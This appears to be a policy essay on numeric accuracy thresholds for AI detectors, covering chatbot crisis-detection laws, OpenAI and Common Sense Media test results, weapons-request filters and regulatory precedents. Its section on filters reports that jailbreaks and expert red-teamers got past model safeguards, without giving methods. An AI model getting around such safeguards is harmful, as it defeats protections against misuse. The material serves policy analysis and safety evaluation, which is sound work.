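### A limit on harm and a limit on misses

The EU's figure limits deaths caused by the whole vehicle. A recall threshold for its pedestrian detector would be a very different rule.

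Suppose a car's pedestrian detector has 95 percent recall, measured image by image. It checks ten images a second, and each pedestrian is in view for three seconds before the car reaches them. If its misses are scattered at random, the chance that it misses the same person in all 30 images is practically zero. But if it always misses people in dark clothing at night, who make up 5 percent of pedestrians, and detects everyone else, its recall is still 95 percent and it misses one pedestrian in 20 in every image. Whether anyone dies also depends on the car's speed, brakes and other sensors.

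A limit on harm covers missed detections. It also covers false alarms, since a car that brakes hard for a shadow may cause a crash behind it. The limit measures both in deaths, and the manufacturer can decide whether to improve the detector, add a radar or make the car drive more slowly.

The threshold is also easier to justify because human drivers kill a known number of people per mile, and legislators can require the same rate or a lower one. They have no comparable reason to choose 95 percent recall over 93 percent.

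Limits on harm also have weaknesses. The evidence arrives slowly, and partly through the deaths the rule is meant to prevent. An average can hide who bears the risk, so a robotaxi fleet could reduce total deaths while killing more cyclists. The EU sensibly combines an overall figure with track tests of specific manoeuvres, which can reveal a dangerous car before it reaches the road.

Aviation regulation connects the two kinds of limit by starting with a tolerable number of accidents and dividing it among the systems that could cause them. An online service could do the same. Suppose users send 10,000 illegal messages a day and a regulator decides that no more than 100 may reach anyone. If the detector is the only safeguard, it needs 99 percent recall. If another safeguard stops half of the messages that the detector misses, 98 percent is enough.

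The arithmetic is easy, but police and hospitals record almost every road death, whereas nobody has a full count of illegal messages.

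## Chatbots that must detect self-harm and dangerous requests

Twelve US states have passed laws that require companies to detect chatbot users in crisis, although nobody has a full count of these users. The laws cover "companion chatbots", which are broadly AI systems that hold humanlike conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user. Campaigners interpret the laws as also covering general assistants such as ChatGPT.

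### What the companion chatbot laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companies from offering a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". New York's law, *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), calls for "a protocol to take reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation". Neither law sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum rate of false alarms.

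The two laws differ in what triggers the referral. New York requires it "upon detection", so a company that made reasonable efforts probably owes no referral to a user it missed. California's requirement depends on what the user expresses, whether or not the company notices. A strict reading would require 100 percent recall, but the company's duty is to maintain a protocol, so one missed user may not prove a breach. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, so the courts may have to settle the question.

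*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares all twelve laws and reports no numeric detection standard in any of them. Oregon's law comes closest to an outside benchmark, requiring companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" when deciding how the chatbot should respond to someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. California and Hawaii require "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. More variants are likely, since state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

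Several states require chatbot companies to report counts. From July 2027, companies in California must report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued. Washington will require companies to publish a similar count, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. Colorado will require reports on how often a chatbot flags suicidal or self-harm behaviour, according to EIN Presswire's *Signed! AI Chatbot Protections Bill*.

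These counts are weak evidence of accuracy, because a rise in referrals could come from more users, more false alarms or a better detector. An earlier version of SB 243 would have provided more evidence. It required independent audits and a count of how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Lawmakers later replaced the audits with self-reporting, and a legislative analysis links this and other changes to the bill's loss of some supporters.

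In September 2026, California's governor signed Adam's Law, which brought back audits for chatbots that children use. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide. Most of its duties begin in July 2027. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, summarise its test results and describe its methods. An outside auditor then examines the company's policies and practices, including how it tested its safeguards, but the law does not require any particular test result. The first audits are due by 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

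Adam's Law requires a stronger response if the company "determines there is a credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. The company must then either notify a linked parent, unless that would endanger the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. The sponsors' press release, California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, says companies must notify a parent, but the text of Adam's Law allows the helpline instead. Because the duty depends on the company's own determination, a company that set a very high cut-off would rarely have to act, although it could face penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child if a court found that it had intentionally broken the law.

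### How many people a miss rate leaves out

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimate of how many users are at risk. About 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users active in a given week had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and about 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

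NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied the 0.15 percent share by 900 million users, which gives 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI published the share in October 2025 and the user count in February 2026, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The next table also shows that 1.8 million people would be at risk if ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and the share stayed the same.

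| Recall | Missed each week, 900 million users | Missed each week, 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 67,500 | 90,000 |
| 99% | 13,500 | 18,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | 1,800 |
| 99.99% | 135 | 180 |
| 99.999% | about 14 | 18 |

At this scale, the difference between detecting 99.9% and 99.99% of cases is more than a thousand people a week. These numbers give the volume, prevalence and miss rate in the expected-harm formula. Severity is much harder to estimate, because most people who express suicidal intent do not die by suicide and nobody knows how many deaths a referral prevents.

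The 0.15 percent figure itself comes from a detector. OpenAI calls it an initial estimate and warns that, because these conversations are so rare, small changes in measurement can change the result substantially. If the detector found only half of the relevant users and flagged nobody wrongly, the true share would be 0.3 percent. Measured accuracy also depends on whether messages or users are counted, since a detector that catches only one of a person's many relevant messages still identifies that person, though perhaps too late.

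### What OpenAI's scores measure

OpenAI also tested its updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The model followed the company's standards 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the previous version. Another AI system graded the replies. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65 percent less common in real use, but did not publish the rate before or after the change.

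The 91 percent measures how often the models replied well, not recall. A model can recognise a crisis and still reply badly, or give a harmless reply without noticing anything wrong. The share of real users in crisis who received a bad reply may not be 9 percent, because OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that its models were likely to handle badly.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used a narrower measure, the share of replies that contained nothing the company prohibits. The updated model scored 93.3 percent on conversations in which users expressed an intention to harm themselves and 89 percent on requests for self-harm instructions. A polite reply that did not address a user's distress might pass this test but violate a law that requires a referral.

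Clinicians also reviewed replies in 630 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. But across the mental health topics they reviewed, they agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 percent of replies. Those agreement rates are for the quality of replies, and agreement on which users are at risk could be higher or lower.

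Disagreement on that scale limits what a clinician's score can prove. Suppose every reply has a correct grade, and each clinician independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 77 percent implies that e is about 13 percent, and agreement of 71 percent implies about 18 percent. A perfect model graded by one clinician would therefore score only about 82 to 87 percent. Averaging several clinicians' grades would raise that score, but only if the clinicians disagree because of mistakes rather than different views of good care.

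An automated grader can produce scores above the ceiling because it applies one company's rules consistently, but those scores don't measure whether the rules are right.

### What a false alarm costs

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its October 2025 figures that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of the 1.35 million people at risk and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would wrongly flag about 900,000 people each week, and its precision would be 59 percent. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, it would wrongly flag nine million, and its precision would fall to 12 percent.

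Whether that is acceptable depends on what a false alarm triggers. A student researching suicide rates can ignore an unwanted hotline number. A needless alert to a parent could expose a private conversation and, in some homes, endanger a teenager. If the company calls the police, officers may arrive at the home of someone who was writing a short story.

Decision theory offers a simple way to choose a cut-off. Let p be the chance that a flagged person is really at risk, B the harm that a response prevents if they are, and C the harm it causes if they are not. Responding does more good than harm on average when:

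p > C ÷ (B + C)

The costs in the table are invented, and B stays the same in every row to keep the comparison simple.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm, as a share of B | Respond when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Show a hotline number | 1/1,000 | 0.1% |
| Have an employee read the conversation | 1/100 | 1% |
| Alert a parent or friend | 1/10 | 9% |
| Call the police | 1/3 | 25% |

One detector may need all four cut-offs, with a different recall at each. California's laws roughly follow this pattern, but without numbers. Any expression of suicidal thoughts should lead to a referral, while the duty to alert a parent or connect a child to a helpline begins only with a "credible and imminent threat". A single recall threshold for "detecting self-harm" would be too low for referrals or too high for parent alerts and helpline connections.

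False alarms may also cause future misses, because users who fear a report may stop confiding in the chatbot. NPR described a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in 2025 after months of telling ChatGPT about her struggles, the depth of which she had hidden from her family, best friend and therapist. Her case shows how much a missed warning can matter, but she might also have hidden the depth of her struggles from a chatbot that could alert a relative. A laboratory test with scripted prompts would not detect this effect, because the prompts stay the same however the company responds to them.

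Detection also reduces everyone else's privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that companies may need to monitor conversations and keep sensitive mental health information to comply.

OpenAI uses a second check before its more intrusive responses. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that adults could name someone to alert if they seemed to be in serious danger. After software flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact, and trained staff decide whether to send a short notice that includes none of the user's messages. OpenAI aims to complete the review within an hour. It acknowledges that a notice may not always reflect what the person is experiencing.

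This review does not help people whom the software misses. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that the company's systems had sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds.

### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

In October 2026, researchers at Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns on children and technology, published an independent test of ChatGPT's crisis detection. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after OpenAI launched a version of the chatbot for teenagers in August.

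For part of the test, the institute wrote 390 mental health prompts, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 needed a crisis response. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, the teen version gave a hotline number in 23 percent of those cases, down from 33 percent before the launch. It recommended a specific kind of medical or mental health professional in 58 percent, down from 68 percent.

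Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reported a milder overall result from the same assessment, with the chatbot missing more than a quarter of warranted referrals. The difference probably depends on what counts as a referral. Telling a teenager to see a doctor without giving a hotline number would count only under the looser definition. SB 243 requires a referral to "crisis service providers", so the stricter count may be closer to the legal duty.

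The institute's director told Indiana Public Media that a chatbot should provide crisis resources "in 100% of the cases". No test of this size could show that, because by the rule of three, even a perfect score on 201 prompts would support a claim of only about 98.5 percent recall. The other 189 prompts matter just as much for setting a threshold, because they can show how often a chatbot gives a hotline number needlessly.

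The institute applied its own benchmark of 95 percent detection, and three categories of severe harm fell short of it, according to Mint's *Is OpenAI’s ‘ChatGPT For Teens’ Unsafe?*. The benchmark has no legal force, but its use is evidence that an outside tester can choose a figure and apply it to a chatbot without access to the company's systems.

The test of parental alerts was less conclusive. Researchers at the Youth AI Safety Institute set up more than a dozen teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and sent explicit messages about self-harm, suicide and disordered eating in sessions of up to an hour. No parent account received an alert, though four alerts arrived during wider testing, from accounts with longer histories. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only three hours after a parent links an account. The institute said that only some of its accounts were within that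 period.

Twelve valid tests without an alert would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the system alerts parents in fewer than about 22 percent of such conversations. Each test on an account still inside the three-hour period weakens that conclusion, because it does not measure how well the detector works once it is on. The delay is still a gap in protection for a parent who has just linked an account. A legal threshold would have to specify whether it applied to the detector or to the whole service from the moment a parent signs up.

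OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times that the testing was flawed and did not reflect how the safeguards work in practice (*ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). Both sides have a stake in the result. OpenAI sells the product, while Common Sense Media sponsored Adam's Law and used the test to argue that ChatGPT fell short of it. The institute also gets some of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, according to Engadget. A test run by a regulator, with agreed prompts and a fixed waiting period, would have avoided much of the dispute.

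### Filters for dangerous requests

Chatbot developers also try to detect users who want help hurting other people. Most requests they miss would lead to no harm, but help with a biological weapon could contribute to a catastrophe.

OpenAI's October 2025 addendum shows how much a score depends on the test. The table gives the share of replies without prohibited content. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals.

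| Subject of the request | Test | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | Deliberately difficult cases | 72% | 80% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | Requests with a known jailbreak added | 92.6% | 95.7% |
| Violent wrongdoing | Deliberately difficult cases | 78.2% | 83.4% |
| Extremism | Deliberately difficult cases | 93.3% | 92.5% |

On non-violent wrongdoing, the newer model would meet a 95 percent threshold on the jailbreak test but not on the other test. This is odd, but the model may have learned to recognise well-known jailbreaks, or the jailbreaks may have contained easier requests. These scores don't include wrongful refusals.

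Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published rates of both missed attacks and added refusals for a filter aimed at chemical, biological and similar weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) trained separate programs to check users' requests and the model's answers, using examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, the filter cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Refusals in a sample of ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points.

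That is roughly 95.6 percent recall with a false positive rate of 0.38 percent. If one conversation in 100,000 involved a dangerous weapons request, only about one blocked conversation in 400 would be dangerous. Such low precision would be intolerable if the company reported every blocked user to the police. If the chatbot only refuses to answer, the false positives mainly inconvenience students and scientists with legitimate questions about chemistry or biology.

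Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported that a later design refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, so developers can make false alarms rare. Recall is harder to establish because the people the filter most needs to stop will keep trying to evade it. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got past all eight stages of Anthropic's earlier filter.

OpenAI reported in the 2025 system card for its o3 and o4-mini models that a monitor for biological risks would have blocked 98.7 percent of the dangerous conversations its testers had collected. The company acknowledged that the test did not account for people who try again after a refusal.

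The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, therefore also measures the effort needed to get around safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The institute's specialists took about ten minutes to find a general way around the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours for the second's. They eventually succeeded against every system they tested. A regulator could require safeguards to withstand a minimum number of hours of expert attack instead of requiring a minimum recall, but the result would depend on which experts it hired and how much they had learned from earlier attempts.

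### What frontier AI laws ask of safeguards

Laws on the most advanced AI models let developers decide how well their filters for dangerous requests must perform. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define levels of risk, decide in advance which risks they will accept, and use safeguards robust enough to withstand deliberate attack. The code does not set a percentage of dangerous requests that these safeguards must block.

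California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, and use outside experts to assess whether their safeguards work. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's approach, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.

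California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. If a developer promised to block 99 percent of dangerous biology requests on a named test, the state could enforce that figure as a numeric threshold. A developer that promised only "robust safeguards" would be much harder to penalise, so the law gives companies a reason to leave numbers out.

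## The general arguments for and against fixed numbers

Lawyers call a requirement such as "block 99 percent" a rule and one such as "use robust safeguards" a standard. Lawmakers decide what a rule means before anyone acts, but they leave much of a standard's meaning to the regulator or court that later judges what a company did.

### When a rule is worth its cost

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of the two forms. Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards cost more to use, because each company has to work out what the phrase requires, and a court may have to do so again. A rule is therefore better value when the same question comes up often. If it costs D more to write than a standard and saves s each time somebody applies it, it becomes cheaper overall after:

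number of uses = D ÷ s

Suppose a numeric threshold for facial age estimation costs £5 million more to set than a phrase like "highly effective", mostly for test images and laboratory work. If it saves £50,000 in legal and expert fees each time a company or regulator has to judge a product, it recovers the extra cost after 100 judgements. The total saving depends on the number of judgements, not on how many faces or messages the product scans.

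| Detection task | How often the same legal question comes up |
|---|---|
| Facial age checks for pornography | Often, since many sites use similar products to enforce the same age limit |
| Matching known child abuse images | Often if a law covers many services, rarely if a regulator orders a few companies to do it |
| Screening job applicants | Often, but the right answer differs from job to job |
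| Recognising chatbot users in crisis | Fairly often, since a dozen states have similar laws, though a few companies serve most users |
| Blocking requests for help with biological weapons | Rarely, since few developers have such models and they change their filters often |

On this reasoning, age checks are the best candidate for a number and filters for weapons requests are among the worst.

Kaplow also separates the timing of a legal decision from its level of detail. Lawmakers can write a crude rule with one figure or a detailed one with a figure for each kind of tool. A detailed rule would avoid many of Ofcom's objections to a single threshold, but would cost more to write.

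Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that governments should require a result when they can measure it cheaply. If they can't, and companies differ too much for one set of procedures to suit them all, governments can require each company to plan and document its own controls. Ofcom's audit of developers' evidence is close to this approach. Coglianese warned in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) that the case for requiring results was still largely theoretical, because researchers had done little to test it.

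### What a number offers

The simplest argument for fixed numbers is that people can obey a law only if they can find out what it requires, and courts can apply a number more predictably than a word like "reasonable". From 1995 to 1999, Montana had no numeric daytime speed limit for cars on its highways and instead required drivers to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed. In 1998 the state's supreme court struck down the rule as too vague, in an appeal by a man whom police had stopped at 85 miles per hour. The legislature set a limit of 75 the next year.

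Accuracy thresholds are harder to enforce than speed limits, however. A police officer can measure a car's speed in seconds, but if a law required "95 percent recall" without specifying the test, people would argue about which test to use instead of what an adjective like "accurate" means.

Numbers also make safeguards easier to compare. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a limit expressed in deaths or dollars can apply to both cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a regulator can demand equal protection against both. They concede that estimating the risks would achieve much the same without a limit. Setting a limit in advance also prevents a company from deciding what is acceptable after it has seen its results.

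Critics of the AI Act's open wording can make the political argument that when the law sets no figure, companies usually decide how many errors are tolerable. An elected body that chose the figure would have to defend it in public. Levy and Perl compare this with speed limits, through which society accepts some accidents in return for mobility.

Experts seem to share the worry about companies. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 specialists in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98. Having governments alone set them scored −0.42, while having panels of governments, companies, academics and affected people set them scored 1.08.

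Regulators have often chosen numbers with less deliberation than this argument assumes. Koessler and colleagues reviewed limits on deaths in other industries and found that most regulators appeared to have copied them from elsewhere, and that few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some of that gap reflects scope, since a limit for one tunnel should be stricter than a limit for a whole industry.

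### Gaming the test

A company can often pass a required test more cheaply by tuning its product to the test than by improving the product, so scores may rise while safety stays the same. This is an example of Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The experts in the 2024 survey broadly agreed that Goodhart's Law affects AI thresholds, with an average score of 1.20.

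In the best-known case, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen in September 2015 of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full pollution controls in the laboratory, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

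The scandal discredited the test more than the limit. Researchers had uncovered the excess emissions by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment and comparing the results with the legal limit. The EU kept its numeric limits and began adding road tests in 2017.

The developer of a content detector could cheat by training it on leaked test images, or by submitting it with a lower cut-off than customers use. Regulators can make this harder by keeping the test images secret, replacing them regularly and checking live services. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) recommends evaluating AI systems in the settings where people use them. It also recommends giving regulators the power to make companies produce evidence about high-risk systems, because companies have little incentive to look for harm.

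Developers would still be tempted to cheat if regulation set no fixed number. A developer facing an audit can polish its paperwork, and one that has to estimate its own risks can estimate them low. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each step towards a biological attack, from the first idea to the release. This would prevent one person from adjusting the total, but it would not help much if all the assessors were biased in the same direction. If five assessors each understated the probability of their step by a fifth, the combined estimate would be about two thirds too low.

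### A floor that becomes a target

Making a detector more accurate costs money, and a company gets no legal credit for exceeding the legal minimum. A company that meets the minimum may therefore stop improving its detector, and one that exceeds it may let accuracy slip.

Something similar happened in English hospitals, which have a target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) found that patients' departures bunched just before the four-hour mark and that doctors admitted more people to meet the target. But the target also cut the affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and their mortality by 14 percent, so they were better off with it even though hospitals aimed for the limit.

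British nuclear regulators reduce the problem by using two limits. They treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means adding safeguards until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A law on detectors could similarly set a minimum recall of 90 percent and require affordable improvements up to 99 percent. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find the duty between the limits vague, so this approach brings back some of the uncertainty that a number is meant to remove.

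### Figures that go out of date

Detectors improve and abusers change their methods, but legislation can take years to amend. A threshold that was demanding when lawmakers set it may become too easy to meet, or may apply to a measure that no longer matters.

The EU AI Act already uses a number that faces this criticism, classing general-purpose models as posing systemic risk if their training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In a public consultation that accompanied the 2024 survey, 14 of 45 participants warned that limits on computing power can quickly become outdated, partly because developers learn to get the same performance from less computing.

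This is a good reason to put the figure in a technical document instead of the statute. A regulator can update such a document far more easily, as NIST did when it tightened its limit on false face matches. The surveyed experts strongly supported "future-proof" thresholds (1.47), by which Schuett and colleagues meant thresholds that authorities update frequently.

Approvals without a number also become outdated. The Royal Statistical Society calls one-off approval a weak form of oversight, because an AI system's performance can drift and developers update their models often. It suggests, among other things, that organisations have a set method for testing whether a new model matches the old one before they switch. The old model's score then becomes the minimum, so nobody has to choose a figure in advance, but the method preserves any weaknesses in the first model.

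### Regulators without data or staff

A regulator needs comparable test results, and people who can interpret them, to choose a sensible figure. It also needs a way to check companies' claims in order to enforce that figure. A regulator that lacks both may choose an arbitrary number and then accept companies' claims without checking them.

The Royal Statistical Society gives an example from English schools, where teachers use AI tools to plan lessons and mark work. Neither Ofsted, which inspects schools, nor Ofqual, which regulates exams, has an explicit mandate to assess how reliable these tools are. Koessler and colleagues add that, for the most advanced models, the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them.

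However, an open standard also needs expertise. To decide whether a tool is "highly effective", a regulator must interpret the same statistics, and must do so again for every disputed product. A shortage of experts may therefore be a reason to prefer a fixed number, if another body can help to set it. The Society itself wants more statisticians inside regulators and proposes no numeric threshold.

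Agencies that work with numeric limits seem to employ many specialists. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) ranked US federal agencies by the share of staff with doctorates, and placed the EPA in the 96th percentile and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the 88th. The ranking does not show whether having experts made numeric limits possible or whether the limits created the need for experts.

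### Permission for the remaining harm

A law that requires 95 percent recall implies that a company may miss 5 percent of harmful cases. For harms such as child abuse, many people think no amount is acceptable. They may conclude that the law should not state a figure, because a figure would appear to approve of the missed cases.

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) explains why such disagreements are hard to settle. Standard decision theory assumes that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, they would value some gamble between A and C exactly as much as B. They would therefore accept a small enough chance of the worst outcome for an ordinary gain. People with "protected values" refuse such trades at any odds, and no calculation of costs and benefits will persuade them.

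Detection is difficult for lawmakers because it involves more than one protected value. Someone may believe both that no abuse image should get through and that no innocent person should come under suspicion, but only a perfect detector would satisfy both beliefs. If the law leaves out the figure, the same errors continue, but no one has to defend them. Levy and Perl therefore consider an explicit figure more honest.

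Food regulators set tolerable levels of contamination without excusing carelessness. The FDA publishes "defect action levels", such as an average of 30 insect fragments per 100 grams of peanut butter, at which it may treat a food as adulterated. Fewer fragments would be better, but growers can't keep out every insect. The FDA can still act against a manufacturer with a dirty factory, even if its product is below the level. A law on detectors could likewise specify that meeting the threshold is no defence for a company that ignored a weakness it knew about.

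### The US nuclear safety goals

The NRC has taken a middle course between a binding limit and an open phrase. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, it faced pressure to explain how safe a reactor had to be. It tried out a set of safety goals from 1983 and adopted a final version as a policy statement in August 1986. The statement contains two numeric objectives:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents.
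- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

About five in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about two in 1,000 died of cancer. The objectives therefore work out to yearly risks of about one in two million and one in 500,000.

The choice of distance affects how strict the cancer objective is. The 1983 version covered people within 50 miles, an area 25 times as large as a ten-mile radius covers. If people were spread evenly and all the risk fell within ten miles, the average risk over 50 miles would be 1/25 of the average over ten.

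Nobody can count deaths this rare, so NRC staff use substitutes that engineers can calculate. The main one is that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. At that rate, 100 reactors would have one such accident a century on average, and about a one in three chance of at least one in 40 years. Core damage does not always release much radiation, so a separate figure of once in 100,000 years covers large early releases.

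The NRC did not make the goals binding because engineers had gaps in their data and could not reliably calculate the risk of a particular plant. The policy statement treats the figures as aiming points, so a plant whose estimated risk exceeds a goal has not automatically broken the law. Plants must still follow all existing regulations, even if they meet the goals.

The goals have nevertheless influenced decisions. As Koessler and colleagues describe, the NRC uses them to judge whether to impose new requirements on existing plants. Since 1998, its guidance has also included related figures for assessing operators' requests to change a plant's approved design or operation. The NRC generally treats a change as very small if it raises the yearly chance of core damage by less than one in a million.

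A regulator of AI detectors could publish similar goals for recall and false alarms, and investigate services that missed them without fining them automatically. This would suit tasks for which test results are still unreliable. But the NRC's goals supplement detailed binding rules for reactors. Many AI detectors are subject to few binding technical rules, and without such rules a company could ignore the goals.

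### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl would go further and bar the sale of a high-risk AI system unless its failure rate is below a fixed limit. A public authority would set the limit for a stated range of conditions, and a system would get a certificate if tests on randomly altered inputs put its failure rate below that limit. Outsiders could challenge the certificate by repeating the test, and a major update or a new use would require a new certificate.

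The main argument for fixed numbers is that a public authority makes the value judgement about what error rate is acceptable, and the tester does only the statistics. A company then can't quietly choose that rate while designing its own test. Levy and Perl say that no major jurisdiction has yet set an acceptable error rate for high-risk AI, and they call for public deliberation before one does.

The evidence for their method supports modest limits much better than extreme ones. On small networks of 300 artificial neurons, where researchers could calculate the exact answer, its estimates were within 1 percent. In a test of a language model with random typing errors, it estimated that 94.44 percent of answers would stay the same, and the true figure was 94.61 percent. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough to check a limit of 5 or 10 percent, but it is 1.7 million times as large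 as the one-in-a-billion limit in Levy and Perl's braking example.

The number of samples is an even bigger obstacle. For a margin of error t and confidence of 99 percent, Hoeffding's inequality gives:

samples = ln(100) ÷ (2t²)

If t is one in a billion, the formula requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, and testing them at a million images a second would take about 73,000 years. If t is one in 1,000, it requires about 2.3 million images, which is feasible for road scenes but not for most illegal content. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative and could force developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

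The units also differ, since aviation's limit is per hour and the method measures failures per altered image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the authority would have to decide how many missed images count as one failure before comparing the two figures.

The certificate is valid only if the samples represent real use, and it lapses if conditions change. The method also assumes that a system's scores follow a normal distribution. When they do not, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the conditions until they do and flagging the excluded conditions as uncertified. This is reasonable if the authority decides what to exclude, but if the developer decides, the certificate might cover only the easy cases.

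### Risk thresholds for advanced AI

Koessler and colleagues recommend a less direct use of numbers for the most advanced models. A company or regulator would first set a risk threshold, such as a maximum increase in the yearly chance of a biological attack. It would then map the steps by which a model could contribute to that harm, and work out how capable the model could become before the risk exceeded the threshold. That level of capability is the capability threshold, at which the company has to add safeguards. Several leading developers already use capability thresholds, which they can check by testing the model.

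The same reasoning can produce a minimum recall for a filter. Suppose the risk threshold allows a model to add one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. Suppose also that an unfiltered model raises each hostile group's chance of success by two in 100,000, and that a group whose request the filter blocks gets no help and does not try again. Then:

required recall = 1 − (limit ÷ added risk without the filter)

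| Hostile groups that use the model each year | Added yearly risk without a filter | Recall the filter needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50,000 | None, since the risk is already within the limit |
| 10 | 1 in 5,000 | 50% |
| 100 | 1 in 500 | 95% |

The calculation gives a reason for choosing 95 percent, which most proposed accuracy thresholds lack. But the result depends on the number of hostile groups, which nobody outside the intelligence services has much basis for estimating. Koessler and colleagues therefore conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. They also think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set the thresholds, although companies can experiment with them first.

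Experts in the 2024 survey were similarly cautious. They agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a model (1.22), but were evenly balanced on whether exceeding one should automatically block the release (0.00). They also worried that companies would play down risks to stay within the limits (1.44).

Respondents gave only moderate support (0.62) to the statement that thresholds should be numeric, and 32 percent neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement. The statement with the most support was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). The questions were about advanced AI in general, and experts on age checks or medical tests might have answered differently. Schuett and colleagues also caution that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable.
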